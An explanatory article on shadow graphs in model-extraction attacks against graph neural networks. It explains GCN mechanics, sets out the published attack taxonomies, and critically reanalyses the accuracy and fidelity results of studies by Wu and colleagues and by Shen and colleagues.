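# Shadow graphs in model extraction: what an attacker gains from data in another part of the same network

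## What is a shadow graph, and why would an attacker have one?

A shadow graph is a network dataset that resembles the private data used to train someone else's machine-learning model. The term is used in research on model extraction, in which an attacker builds a working copy of a model that its owner keeps private. Suppose a firm sorts the members of a social network by interest, using a classifier trained on one community, such as the users in one country. A rival wants the classifier but cannot see that community. It can see another community on the same network, with the same kinds of profiles and friendships. The firm's community is the target graph, and its classifier is the target model. The community the rival can see is the shadow graph, and the copy it builds is the surrogate.

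The rival can use the shadow graph in two ways. It can train a surrogate directly on the graph without ever contacting the firm, or it can submit some or all of the graph to the firm's model as a query graph and train on the answers. The literature often calls both extraction, although in the first case the surrogate contains nothing from the firm.

### How a graph network classifies nodes

The firm's classifier does node classification. Each node (a user) has features, such as the words in a profile, and belongs to a class. The owner knows the class of some nodes and wants a model to predict the rest. A graph neural network bases each prediction on the node's own features and on those of the nodes linked to it. The standard design is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With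 two layers it computes

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â · X · W₀) · W₁)

X is a table with one row per node and one column per feature. Kipf and Welling build Â from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. They link every node to itself, then scale each entry by the number of links at both ends. The entry for two linked nodes i and j becomes 1/√((dᵢ+1)(dⱼ+1)), where d is a node's number of neighbours. For a user with three friends, the link to a friend who has eight friends gets the weight 1/√(4×9), or one sixth, and the user's own features get one quarter. Multiplying X by Â replaces each user's row with a weighted sum of the user's and their friends' rows.

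W₀ and W₁ are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. W₀ condenses the features into a smaller set of hidden units, and ReLU sets any negative value to zero. The second multiplication by Â adds information from friends of friends. W₁ then converts the hidden units into one score per class, and softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities. An attacker may receive a soft label, which is the whole row of probabilities, or a hard label, which is only the name of the most likely class.

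W₀ has one row per feature and one column per hidden unit, and W₁ has one row per hidden unit and one column per class. Neither size depends on the number of nodes. Cora, a widely used citation network, has 2,708 papers, 1,433 word features and 7 subject classes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, split it into a target graph of 1,408 papers and a shadow graph of 1,300, and used 16 hidden units. W₀ therefore has 22,928 numbers and W₁ has 112, whichever part the model is trained on. The size of Â does depend on the number of nodes, but Â is an input and is not learned, so weights trained on one part can be used on the other without changes.

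A usable shadow graph has to come from the same domain as the target graph, in the narrow sense of having the same feature columns, in the same order, and the same classes. Graphs from the same broad field may not meet this requirement. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are all citation networks with word features, but they have 1,433, 3,703 and 500 features and 7, 6 and 3 classes, respectively. Because the number of features differs, weights trained on one cannot be multiplied with the feature table of another.

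Weights that can run on another graph may still predict poorly there. According to the survey *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020), what a GCN learns may depend strongly on the links in its training graph. A distribution gap is any difference between the target and shadow graphs in features, class proportions, links, or how these relate to the labels. Matching the matrix sizes does not remove this gap.

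### Fixed graphs and unseen ones

A transductive model works on one fixed graph, with all the nodes present during training, including the unlabelled ones whose classes it will predict. An inductive model can also handle nodes and whole graphs that were absent from training. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, an inductive method that learns functions for combining the features of a sample of a node's neighbours. The paper includes tests on protein-interaction graphs that were not used in training.

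Kipf and Welling built the GCN for the transductive case, but whether a GCN is transductive or inductive depends more on how it is used than on its formula. Hamilton and colleagues obtained an inductive variant that differs from the original layer only by a minor normalisation constant. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) states that transductive models need retraining whenever new nodes arrive. Taken literally, this is too strong for a GCN, since its weights will run on any graph with matching feature columns, but it is fairer as a description of what the model was for. An early paper on the subject, *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks* (DeFazio and Ramesh, 2019), makes the milder point that a GCN's design does not suit it to unseen nodes.

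Whether an attacker can query a service with shadow nodes depends on what inputs the service accepts. He, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, describe a transductive service in which the customer submits only a node's ID, because the graph was supplied during training. A user from another community has no ID there. The inductive services that Shen and colleagues attack take a node together with its surrounding subgraph, so they will classify shadow nodes as readily as any others. *CITED* (2026), a paper on defending graph models, defines transductive extraction so that every query node and edge lies inside the target graph. Under that definition, a rival who holds only a separate community cannot query the service and can train only on its own data.

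### What counts as a successful copy

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes the usual form of extraction. The attacker knows nothing about the target's weights, architecture or training data. It submits inputs, records the labels or probabilities the target returns, and trains a surrogate to reproduce them.

The two standard measures of success, accuracy and fidelity, come from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). For node classification, accuracy is the share of test nodes on which a model gives the true label. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and target give the same label, right or wrong. The two can differ when the target makes mistakes. If the target is right on 80 nodes out of 100, a perfect imitation has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of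 80%, while a surrogate that gets every node right has a fidelity of 80% and an accuracy of 100%. Two models that are each 80% accurate might agree on every node, or on only 60 if they never err on the same one. Fidelity cannot fall below the sum of the two accuracies minus one. So when a paper reports a respectable fidelity for two accurate models, some of that agreement comes simply from both being right.

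Jagielski and colleagues link accuracy to theft and fidelity to reconnaissance. An attacker bent on theft wants a model that does the task, in order to stop paying for the service, as the cleverhans blog post *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020) explains. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a model that behaves like the target, to study it privately and prepare a further attack, for example by finding altered inputs that fool the surrogate and will probably fool the target too. If the target is a fraud detector, a competing payment company would want accuracy, while a fraudster would want fidelity in order to learn which frauds the detector misses.

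Shen and colleagues consider reconnaissance impractical without contact with the target. Their reasoning holds for the target's errors, because a surrogate trained only on the true labels of other nodes has no direct evidence of them. The surrogate might still make some of the same errors, since similar models trained on similar data may fail in similar places, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

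The choice of nodes used to measure success also matters. Wu and colleagues define success as agreement on the nodes of the target graph. Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) evaluate *Dagger*, a recent attack that uses only hard labels, on nodes that the attacker did not query. A surrogate could do well on one measure and poorly on the other. A rival that plans to use the copy on its own community would care more about accuracy there than about either measure.

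### Seven combinations of knowledge

In a paper first circulated in 2020, Wu and colleagues classify attackers by whether they have each of three things: node features from the target graph, links from the target graph, and a shadow graph. Their classification leaves out one of the eight possible combinations, the one in which the attacker has nothing. Later data-free attacks cover that case by using synthetic queries. Attackers who know part of the target graph usually learn it through attack nodes, which are nodes in that graph that they control or can see.

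| Attack | Target graph's features | Target graph's links | Shadow graph | What the surrogate trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | Attack nodes only | Around the attack nodes | No | Attack nodes, plus neighbours with estimated features |
| Attack-1 | Attack nodes only | None | No | Attack nodes, joined by generated links |
| Attack-2 | None | Whole graph | No | The real links, with each node's index standing in for its features |
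| Attack-3 | None | None | Yes | The shadow graph and its own labels |
| Attack-4 | Attack nodes only | Around the attack nodes | Yes | The data of Attack-0 and the shadow graph, left unconnected |
| Attack-5 | Attack nodes only | None | Yes | The data of Attack-1 and the shadow graph, left unconnected |
| Attack-6 | None | Whole graph | Yes | Separate models in the manner of Attack-2 and Attack-3, with another combining their outputs |

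In the Attack-0 scenario, an attacker opens several accounts in a financial credit network and so knows their profiles and their transactions with others. In Attack-1, a security flaw exposes profiles but no transactions. Attack-2 applies to a social network where friendships are public but profiles are private.

In all four attacks that use a shadow graph, some of the graph's nodes come with true labels, and the attacker never submits the graph to the target. Attack-3 therefore involves no queries. It is ordinary training on similar data, followed by a comparison with the target, so it hardly counts as extraction under the definition in *GraphIP-Bench*. The other three attacks query the target only about attack nodes. Shen and colleagues study a case in which the attacker sends an outside graph to the target and trains on the replies. The table has no row for this case, which they distinguish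 from Attack-3.

### The other meaning of "shadow"

The word "shadow" has an older use in privacy research that is easy to confuse with this one. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains several shadow models, which imitate the target, on datasets it chose, so it knows which records each one trained on. It labels each shadow model output "in" or "out", depending on whether the record was in that model's training data, and trains a separate classifier to tell the two apart. It then applies the classifier to the target's outputs. The attacker needs the shadow models only to train the classifier and can discard them afterwards, whereas in model extraction the goal is the copy itself.

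Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021) applied the method to graphs in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*. They first trained the shadow model on the target's outputs for the attacker's nodes, as one would train a surrogate for extraction, though for a different purpose. They then replaced those outputs with true labels, so this step needed no queries, and found no significant change in the attack's success. A membership classifier needs only the typical difference between a model's outputs on nodes it was trained on and nodes it wasn't, which a loose imitation can supply. Fidelity requires the copy to agree with the target on individual nodes, so this result doesn't show that an extraction attacker can skip the queries too.

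Attacks also differ in the shadow data they require. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that membership attacks generally assume shadow data from the same distribution as the target's. He et al.'s attack, which infers whether two nodes of the target graph share a link, can use shadow data from a different domain, such as a chemical network when the target graph is a citation network. Its classifier uses distances between the two nodes' outputs and the uncertainty of those outputs, so the shadow and target data can have different numbers of classes, although data from the same domain did give better results. A surrogate has to produce the target's own classes, so it can't ignore differences in classes in this way.

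### Who could plausibly hold one

A shadow graph is appealing partly because it uses data from elsewhere in the network, so the attacker needs no accomplices inside the target graph. Gathering data from inside the target is hard. In *Towards Extracting Graph Neural Network Models via Prediction Queries*, Wu, Pan and Yuan (2021) imagine an attacker who blends in with the ordinary users of a social network and gathers information from neighbours. DeFazio and Ramesh assumed full access to everyone within two steps of one user, but conceded that this was unrealistic because it would take roughly 10,000 cooperating users in a network where people have hundreds of friends.

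A shadow graph is easiest to get for citation data, because texts and references are often public and frequently come with subject categories. That openness also makes a model trained on such data less worth stealing, which is awkward for a literature that relies so heavily on the citation datasets Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

On social networks, how easily an attacker can get a shadow graph depends on what is public. Shen and colleagues give the example of two Twitter samples with no users in common, one used to train the target model and the other held by the attacker. If profiles and connections are both public, an attacker with enough time could crawl the second sample. Shen and colleagues note that Instagram and Tinder hide the relationships of private accounts, so an attacker may collect profiles without links and have to guess the links.

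Wu and colleagues envision an attacker with privileged access to another region of the same network. The model's owner may have the right or capacity to train on only one part of a large network, and the attacker may have the same right or capacity for another part. In a similar case, the attacker is a competitor with its own network. In *LinkThief* (2024), which also concerns the theft of links, a rival company uses its own social network as the shadow dataset. To extract a model, that company would still have to convert its user records into the target's feature columns, and it may not know what those are.

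It seems doubtful that an outsider would have a suitable graph for financial fraud detection. Shen and colleagues list it, along with drug interactions and recommendation, among the applications where such graphs are widely available. This is reasonable for drug and protein data, but banks do not normally publish their customers' transactions, so the plausible holder of such a graph is another bank. An attacker that trains without querying the target also needs true labels for some of its nodes, and a crawler that can read a profile usually cannot determine whether the account is fraudulent. If the target accepts outside nodes, the attacker can use the target's answers in place of missing labels, though Shen and colleagues assume that their attacker also has true labels for the query graph.

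Song and colleagues object to the amount of data such attacks assume the attacker has, which they put at 30% of the target's training graph. In fact, Shen and colleagues used 30% of the whole dataset for the query graph and a separate 20% to train the target, so their attacker has 1.5 times as many nodes as the target was trained on. If anything, this strengthens the objection. But Song and colleagues instead propose a budget of 5% of the nodes in the target graph itself, and an attacker who has only a shadow graph lacks access to those nodes.

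An attacker may not need a closely matching graph when the target is a large model that serves many different graphs. In one experiment in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the attacker did not know which datasets the target had trained on and queried it with three other public graphs, yet obtained a surrogate of comparable performance. Most of this research concerns classifiers for a single network, and for these the attacker still needs a close match. Wu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both made the attacker's graph by dividing up a public dataset, so its features and classes fit the target's from the start. A rival with data from a real second community would have to establish that fit before training anything.

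## How closely does a model trained only on the shadow graph match the target?

In Attack-3, the attacker trains a surrogate model only on the shadow graph. Wu and colleagues tried this on three citation networks, and each time the surrogate came within one percentage point of the target's accuracy. Someone with similar data can therefore build a similarly good classifier. The surrogate's fidelity, the share of nodes to which it gave the same label as the target, was 71% to 82%. This result is harder to interpret, because two good classifiers agree on many nodes even if neither influenced the other.

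### Training the surrogate

The attacker collects the features and links of the shadow graph, along with labels for some of its nodes, and trains a surrogate GCN on them. Wu and colleagues use the same two-layer design for the surrogate as for the target, in effect assuming that the attacker guesses the architecture correctly.

The training is semi-supervised, meaning that the model learns from labelled and unlabelled nodes together. On each pass, the GCN computes its table of class probabilities, Z, for the whole shadow graph, and the attacker adds up a loss over the labelled nodes:

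loss = −Σ log Z[v, y(v)]

Here y(v) is the label of node v, and Z[v, y(v)] is the probability that the surrogate assigns to that label. A node whose true class gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one whose true class gets 0.1 adds 2.3. Training adjusts the weights W₀ and W₁ to reduce the total loss. Unlabelled nodes have no term in the sum, but their features still affect it because Â passes those features to any labelled node within two links. Wu and colleagues run 200 training passes. On each pass, they set about half of the hidden values, chosen at random, to zero. This standard technique, called dropout, keeps the model from relying too heavily on a few of those values.

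The surrogate's trained weights, W₀ and W₁, are the copy. To classify the target graph's nodes, the experimenters put that graph's features and links into the GCN formula with these weights. The loss doesn't depend on the target, so the target has no effect on the weights.

Wu and colleagues describe the goal of attacking a GCN as reconstructing its weights. Attack-3 produces weight matrices with the same dimensions as the target's, but there is no reason to expect the same values. Even two models that behave identically can have different weights, because reordering the hidden units (the columns of W₀ and the matching rows of W₁) doesn't change any prediction. The experimenters therefore have to compare the models' predictions, which they can do because they have both graphs and both models. An attacker with only the shadow graph can check its model's accuracy on labelled shadow nodes it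 has set aside, but it can't measure the model's fidelity because it has neither the target graph nor the target's answers.

### Dividing one network into two

To get a target graph and a shadow graph from the same network, Wu and colleagues first looked for communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. They used greedy modularity maximisation, a method that Clauset, Newman and Moore published in 2004. Modularity is a score for any division of a network into communities:

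Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the communities. The network has m links, L of them lie inside the community, and d is the total number of link ends at the community's nodes. L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the community. The squared term is roughly the share that would fall there if someone rewired the network at random but kept each node's number of links the same. For example, two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in all. With each triangle as its own community, L is 3 and d is 7 for both, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. With all six nodes in one community, Q is zero.

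The algorithm starts with each node in its own community. At each step it merges the two communities whose union raises Q the most, and it stops when no merger would raise Q. On the triangles it stops at two communities. The algorithm is greedy and never undoes a merger, so it can miss the best division.

Wu and colleagues then divided the communities between the target graph and the shadow graph, but they do not explain how they chose which went where. Keeping communities whole preserves most nodes' neighbourhoods, whereas a random division into halves would cut about half of all links. It also more closely resembles the situation of a rival with access to a different part of a social network. However, the two parts may differ in their mix of subjects, since papers tend to cite others on the same subject, and Wu and colleagues do not give class proportions for either part.

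Wu and colleagues describe the target and shadow graphs as almost equal in size, but the reported sizes fit that description for only one of the three networks, Cora. In Citeseer, the target graph has 1,320 of the 3,327 nodes, or 40%. A shadow graph made of the other 2,007 would be about 50% larger than the target.

The node counts for Pubmed are a bigger problem. The paper gives the target graph 1,408 nodes and calls this about 50% of the network, but Pubmed has 19,717 nodes, so 1,408 is 7% and half would be about 9,860. The paper puts the remaining nodes at 1,300. Both counts match Cora's, so they look like a copying error, and the 50% may well be right. But readers can't tell whether the Pubmed surrogate was trained on 1,300 nodes or several times as many.

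The test sets are also unclear. Wu and colleagues write that their other settings match those of the attacks without a shadow graph. For Cora, these are 140 labelled nodes for training, 300 for validation (checking the model during development) and 1,000 for testing. These total 1,440 nodes, but the target graph has only 1,408. The Citeseer settings total 1,620, which is also more than the number of nodes in its target graph. Some of these sets must have been smaller or overlapped.

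### Accuracy and fidelity

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Citeseer | 69.7% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Pubmed | 80.6% | 79.9% | 81.8% |

Even with 1,000 test nodes, the largest gap in accuracy would be seven nodes, too few to say that the target is the better classifier. An attacker who wants only a working model and has a labelled shadow graph this similar seems to lose almost nothing by never querying the target.

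Attack-3 had lower fidelity than Attack-0, in which the attacker queries the target about nodes inside the target graph and trains on the answers. With about a quarter of the nodes under the attacker's control, Attack-0 reached a fidelity of 89.6% on Cora, 84.8% on Citeseer and 89.0% on Pubmed. But its surrogates were less accurate than those of Attack-3, by as much as six points on Pubmed. The comparison is imperfect because the Attack-0 targets trained on the whole network instead of part of it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if surrogates learn to copy the target, including its mistakes, from its answers, and learn the task itself from true labels.

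### How much agreement to expect without copying

If the target has accuracy a and the surrogate has accuracy b, their agreement is lowest, at a + b − 1, when they never err on the same node. The more accurate model must be right where the other is wrong on at least a fraction |a − b| of all nodes, so agreement can be no higher than 1 − |a − b|.

These limits are far apart, so it helps to have a reference point between them. Suppose the two models make their errors independently and spread them evenly over the wrong classes. Both are right on ab of the nodes and both are wrong on (1 − a)(1 − b). With C classes there are C − 1 wrong answers to each node, so when both are wrong they pick the same one with probability 1/(C − 1). The expected agreement is

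ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(C − 1)

For Cora, with seven classes, this is 0.816 × 0.809 + (0.184 × 0.191)/6. The product of the accuracies is 0.660 and the second term adds only 0.006, for a total of about 0.67. The same calculation for all three datasets gives:

| Dataset | Lowest possible agreement | With independent errors | Observed fidelity | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.5% | 66.6% | 79.0% | 99.3% |
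| Citeseer | 38.9% | 50.1% | 71.4% | 99.5% |
| Pubmed | 60.5% | 66.3% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

Most of the agreement would therefore be expected even if the surrogate and the target made independent errors. Fidelity exceeds the figure for independent errors by 12 points on Cora, 15 on Pubmed and 21 on Citeseer. Even unrelated classifiers rarely make independent errors, because some nodes are harder for all of them to classify, so some of this excess may not come from the attack.

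Two models can agree more often when they find the same papers hard, even if neither has copied the other. Suppose that 60 of 100 papers are easy and 40 lie on the border between two subjects. Both models get every easy paper right, and each in effect tosses its own coin between the two subjects for each border paper, so both are 80% accurate. They agree on the 60 easy papers and half of the border papers, which makes 80 in total. If their errors were spread evenly over all 100 papers and seven subjects, they would agree on only about 65.

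Two GCNs are likely to misclassify some of the same nodes because both classify the target graph using the same features and links. For example, if a paper on neural networks cites almost only papers on genetic algorithms, multiplying by Â mixes its words with theirs. Any GCN that has learned to recognise genetic algorithms will probably misclassify it, whichever half of Cora it was trained on. The surrogate in this experiment also shares the target's architecture, which should make their errors more alike. A surrogate with a different architecture might agree with the target less often, but Wu and colleagues do not test one for this attack.

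The published figures limit how many mistakes the two models can share. Let a and b be the models' accuracies, F the fidelity, and s the share of nodes on which both give the same wrong label. Both models are right on F − s of the nodes, so both are wrong on 1 − a − b + F − s. Since s cannot be larger than the share on which both are wrong, it is at most (F + 1 − a − b)/2. For Cora that is 8.25% of the nodes, while the target is wrong on 18.4%. If all the figures come from the same test nodes, the surrogate repeats at most 45% of the target's mistakes on Cora, 54% on Citeseer and 55% on Pubmed.

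Similar reasoning gives a lower limit on the share of the target's mistakes that Attack-0's surrogates repeat. The two models cannot both be right on more nodes than the surrogate gets right, so any fidelity above the surrogate's own accuracy must come from shared mistakes. The surrogates therefore repeat at least 53% of the target's mistakes on Cora, 57% on Citeseer and 77% on Pubmed. On every dataset, this minimum is higher than the maximum share that Attack-3's surrogates can have repeated. The difference between the attacks is clearer here than in the fidelity scores, which consist mainly of nodes that both models get right.

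### Why fidelity levels off

Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the shadow graph relative to the target graph. A larger shadow graph made the surrogate considerably more accurate, but its fidelity rose and then leveled off. They attribute this limit to the target being transductive, which they believe makes it hard to closely replicate.

The surrogate's accuracy is evidence against that explanation. If weights trained on one graph did not carry over to another, accuracy should also be lower, but the surrogate classifies the target graph about as well as the target does. Transductive training could still have some effect. The target was trained using the features and links of its own test nodes, so its weights may fit that graph in ways that training on another graph would not reproduce. Running the same attack on an inductive target, which is trained without the test nodes, would show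 how much this matters, but Wu and colleagues did not do so.

Fidelity would have a ceiling even without any such effect, because the surrogate learns from true labels. If it classified every node correctly, its fidelity would equal the target's accuracy, which is 81.6% on Cora, 69.7% on Citeseer and 80.6% on Pubmed. The observed fidelities are already within three points of these values. As the surrogate improves, it corrects some mistakes that the target does not make, which raises fidelity, and some that they share, which lowers it. On Citeseer and Pubmed, fidelity already exceeds the target's accuracy, so a perfect classifier would be a slightly worse copy than the attacker's current surrogate. More data of this kind can therefore make the surrogate more accurate without making it a closer copy.

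### Whether this counts as extraction

Shen and colleagues object that Attack-3 cannot realistically serve reconnaissance because it involves no queries. Wu and colleagues' own formal definition of extraction also counts against Attack-3. Under that definition, the attacker controls some nodes in the target graph, submits queries from them and tries to build a surrogate that gives the target's answer on every node. Attack-3 has the same aim, but its attacker controls no nodes in the target graph and submits no queries.

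Attack-3 is hard to call theft, because the attacker trains on similar data and takes nothing from the owner. A legitimate competitor would probably do the same. One could still defend the label by the outcome alone, since the attacker gets the accurate surrogate a thief wants and the owner of a paid service loses a customer either way. Attack-3 does measure how little protection secrecy gives a model when others hold equivalent data.

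To show the value of queries, Shen and colleagues compare Attack-3's fidelity of 81.8% on Pubmed with their own attack's 89.8% to 92.4%. But their surrogates were more accurate than Attack-3's, and so were their targets, at 90.5% to 92.4% against 80.6%. If errors were independent, models as accurate as theirs would agree on 79% to 81% of nodes, compared with 66% for the pair in Attack-3. That difference is larger than the one in fidelity, so accuracy alone could account for the result. Shen and colleagues add that they trained their surrogate on less data. Their query graph had 30% of Pubmed's nodes, or about 5,900, so this is true if the shadow graph in Attack-3 was really half of Pubmed, but not if it had the stated 1,300 nodes.

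The objection is also in some tension with another finding by Shen and colleagues. Accuracy and fidelity were strongly correlated across their surrogates, with correlations between 0.957 and 0.988 for the three target architectures. They conclude that an attacker whose goal is reconnaissance can concentrate on accuracy and expect fidelity to follow. If that were true in general, Attack-3 would serve reconnaissance well, since its surrogate is nearly as accurate as the target. It isn't, because the agreement that accuracy guarantees shrinks quickly as accuracy falls. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of nodes, but if each is 70% accurate, the guaranteed minimum is 40%. Even when the target is rarely wrong and high accuracy brings high fidelity, most of the agreement is on nodes that the target classifies correctly, while the attacker wants to know about the nodes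 it gets wrong.

Shen and colleagues therefore seem to be right about reconnaissance, although the limits on shared mistakes are stronger evidence for their claim than their own comparison is. A fraudster who studied a surrogate like the one for Cora would find, at best, fewer than half of the real detector's mistakes. The surrogate would also make mistakes that the detector does not, and the fraudster could not tell the two kinds apart without trying them on the target.

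### Where the labels come from

An attacker who sends no queries needs labels from a source other than the target. Wu and colleagues write only that the attacker can obtain labels for some of the shadow nodes, without saying where they come from. Their notation suggests that these are true labels, because they write the shadow labels as Y′, using Y for labels and P for the target's predictions. In the experiments, the labels presumably came with the public datasets.

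One sentence in their results gives the attacker about 10% of the nodes, both in Attack-3 and in the three attacks that combine a shadow graph with knowledge of the target graph. If these are nodes in the target graph, the sentence contradicts the definition of Attack-3, which gives the attacker none. The wording may be loose, or the 10% may refer to labelled shadow nodes in the case of Attack-3.

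Later software does not settle the question. PyGIP, an open-source library, has its own versions of these attacks, and its *pygip* page on PyPI includes logs of sample runs. Its "Attack 3" reached a fidelity of 78.9% and an accuracy of 81.5% on Cora, very near the published figures. But according to the PyGIP documentation, this version queries the target about selected nodes from one subgraph and merges that subgraph with another, which is a different attack from the one in the paper. The Cora log is consistent with the documentation, since the list that marks training nodes has 1,977 entries, while the paper's shadow graph has only 1,300 nodes.

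The close match in results therefore does not replicate Attack-3 as Wu and colleagues describe it. It also raises the possibility that their experiment used some of the target's answers, in which case 79.0% would overstate what an attacker can achieve without queries. The other runs don't help settle this. The program crashed on Citeseer, and the developers commented in the PyPI logs that the original implementation failed. On Pubmed, it stopped because the file listing the target graph's nodes was missing. That file might also have clarified the size of the split.

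### The missing comparison

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the target agrees with an independently trained model. The simplest control would be a second GCN trained on the target graph with the same labels but different random starting weights. Because dropout and the starting weights are random, the two models would not agree on every node. If they agreed on 82% of Cora, the surrogate's 79.0% would be about as good as training without queries can get. If they agreed on 98%, the change of graph would be greatly reducing the surrogate's agreement with the target. Training the second model on a different set of labelled nodes would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels and how much from the graph.

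The paper's closest thing to a baseline is a plain neural network that ignores links, which Wu and colleagues use to show the value of generated links in Attack-1. Its fidelity was 59.0% on Cora, 63.2% on Citeseer and 76.1% on Pubmed. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Attack-3, because the target in this test was trained on the whole network. But the Pubmed result suggests that high fidelity can mean little when there are only three classes, since the model matched the target on about three in four nodes without using any links.

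If the shadow labels were true labels, the surrogate in Attack-3 was trained independently of the target, and its fidelity is more useful as a baseline for other attacks than as a measure of its own success. An attack that queries the target would have to exceed 79.0% on this division of Cora, with the same target and test nodes, to show that the queries helped. The figure also matters to an owner trying to prove theft, because a competitor who honestly trained a GCN on the neighbouring community would agree with the owner's model about as often.

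## What changes when the attacker can query the target with the shadow graph?

An attacker who submits the shadow graph to the target learns how the target classifies each shadow node, including the nodes it gets wrong. Attack-3, as described, doesn't collect this information, but Shen and colleagues built an attack that does. When the target returned soft labels, their surrogates agreed with it on 78% to 97% of test nodes, depending on the dataset and the target's design. It is hard to tell how much of that agreement came from the queries, because their attacker also has a true label for every node it submits.

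### Fitting a surrogate to the answers

For each node in the query graph, the attacker sends the inductive target that node and its neighbours up to a few links away in that graph. The target returns either a soft label, an embedding or a pair of t-SNE coordinates. An embedding is a list of 64, 128 or 256 numbers that the target computes on the way to a classification. t-SNE is a method for drawing maps of data that places similar items close together, and a service might return its coordinates if it offers customers a picture of their network.

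The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. It picks a graph network of its own as an encoder and trains it to reproduce the replies. If r(v) is the reply for node v, ĥ(v) is the encoder's output for that node and n is the number of query nodes, the loss is

L_R = (1/n) Σ ‖ĥ(v) − r(v)‖

This is the average distance between the encoder's output and the target's reply. If the target returns the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the encoder gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), that node's distance is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. The same formula works for all three kinds of reply because each is a list of numbers.

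An embedding or a map position does not name a class, so the attacker needs a second step. It freezes the encoder and trains a small ordinary neural network, O, to turn the encoder's outputs into classes:

L_P = −(1/n) Σ log O(ĥ(v))[y(v)]

Here y(v) is the node's label, and O(ĥ(v))[y(v)] is the probability the classifier gives that label. This is the same kind of loss as in Attack-3, averaged over the query nodes. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker has obtained these labels.

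With soft labels the second step isn't strictly necessary, because the largest probability already indicates a class. Using it anyway moves the surrogate towards the truth where the target is wrong, which should raise accuracy and lower fidelity. The effect is probably weak on Pubmed. It has three classes, so the classifier receives only three numbers per node, which lets it move the boundaries between classes but not identify the target's individual mistakes.

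Shen and colleagues also consider an attacker who has the nodes' features but not their links. Before the first query, this attacker joins each node to the nodes with the most similar features, then revises those links with a graph-learning method called IDGL. In one test on Citeseer, the surrogate was 41.1% accurate with random links, 73.7% with links between similar nodes, 87.9% with the revised links and 87.7% with the real links.

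Guessed links do as well as real ones. Shen and colleagues point out that real links can be noisy or incomplete, while IDGL chooses links that help with classification. Their sampling method probably contributes too. The query graph is a random 30% of the nodes, and a link survives only if both its ends are in the sample, which happens about 9% of the time. On Pubmed that leaves roughly 4,000 of 44,000 links for 5,900 nodes, so an attacker without links is missing few real ones.

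### Results on six datasets

For each dataset, Shen and colleagues randomly split the nodes, using 20% to train the target, 30% to form the query graph and 50% for testing. Three of the datasets are citation networks (DBLP, Pubmed and a version of Citeseer). In the others, links join physicists who have worked together, papers with a shared author (ACM), or photographic products that Amazon customers bought together.

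The targets used three architectures: GraphSAGE, which here averages over a sample of neighbours; a graph attention network (GAT), which learns a weight for each neighbour; and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds the neighbours up. The researchers tried all three for the surrogate as well and repeated every combination five times. The table gives the results for GraphSAGE surrogates with real links, as ranges over the three target architectures.

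| Dataset | Target accuracy | Fidelity with soft labels | Fidelity with embeddings | Fidelity with map coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 83.8–87.2% | 79.9–88.4% | 79.0–90.4% | 69.0–74.8% |
| Pubmed | 90.5–92.4% | 89.8–92.4% | 90.5–94.1% | 73.3–88.8% |
| Citeseer | 91.0–91.8% | 80.6–90.9% | 81.1–91.4% | 66.7–70.7% |
| Coauthor Physics | 95.3–96.5% | 94.8–97.4% | 93.8–97.0% | 81.7–84.9% |
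| ACM | 92.9–93.7% | 88.9–93.2% | 87.4–94.1% | 86.8–93.6% |
| Amazon Photo | 85.6–95.3% | 77.8–93.1% | 84.6–94.1% | 67.6–74.1% |

Embeddings were usually a little more useful to the attacker than soft labels. Map coordinates were much less useful on most datasets, although the attacker could still train a working classifier from these two numbers per node.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the attacker need not know the target's architecture, which is fair if the attacker only wants a usable model. But on five of the six datasets, fidelity was highest when the surrogate and target had the same architecture. With soft labels, a GraphSAGE surrogate agreed with a GraphSAGE target on 90.9% of Citeseer nodes and with a GIN target on 80.6%.

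The same figures weaken the advice that an attacker can pursue accuracy and expect fidelity to follow. That advice rests on the strong correlation between the two, which was just as strong for attackers without links, at 0.967 to 0.991. But the correlation seems to pool easy datasets with hard ones and informative replies with poor ones, and accuracy and fidelity rise and fall together across such differences. An attacker faces one target on one dataset. On Pubmed with soft labels, the surrogates of the GAT and GraphSAGE targets had almost the same accuracy, 86.9% and 87.1%, but their fidelity was 89.8% and 92.4%.

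To see how many queries the attack needs, Shen and colleagues shrank the query graph on Pubmed. With embeddings from a GraphSAGE target, the surrogate was 83.9% accurate when the attacker submitted 3% of the network's nodes (about 590) and 87.0% when it submitted 27%, a gain of about three points with nine times as many queries. But the attacker also had fewer true labels when it submitted fewer nodes, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the queries from the effect of the labels.

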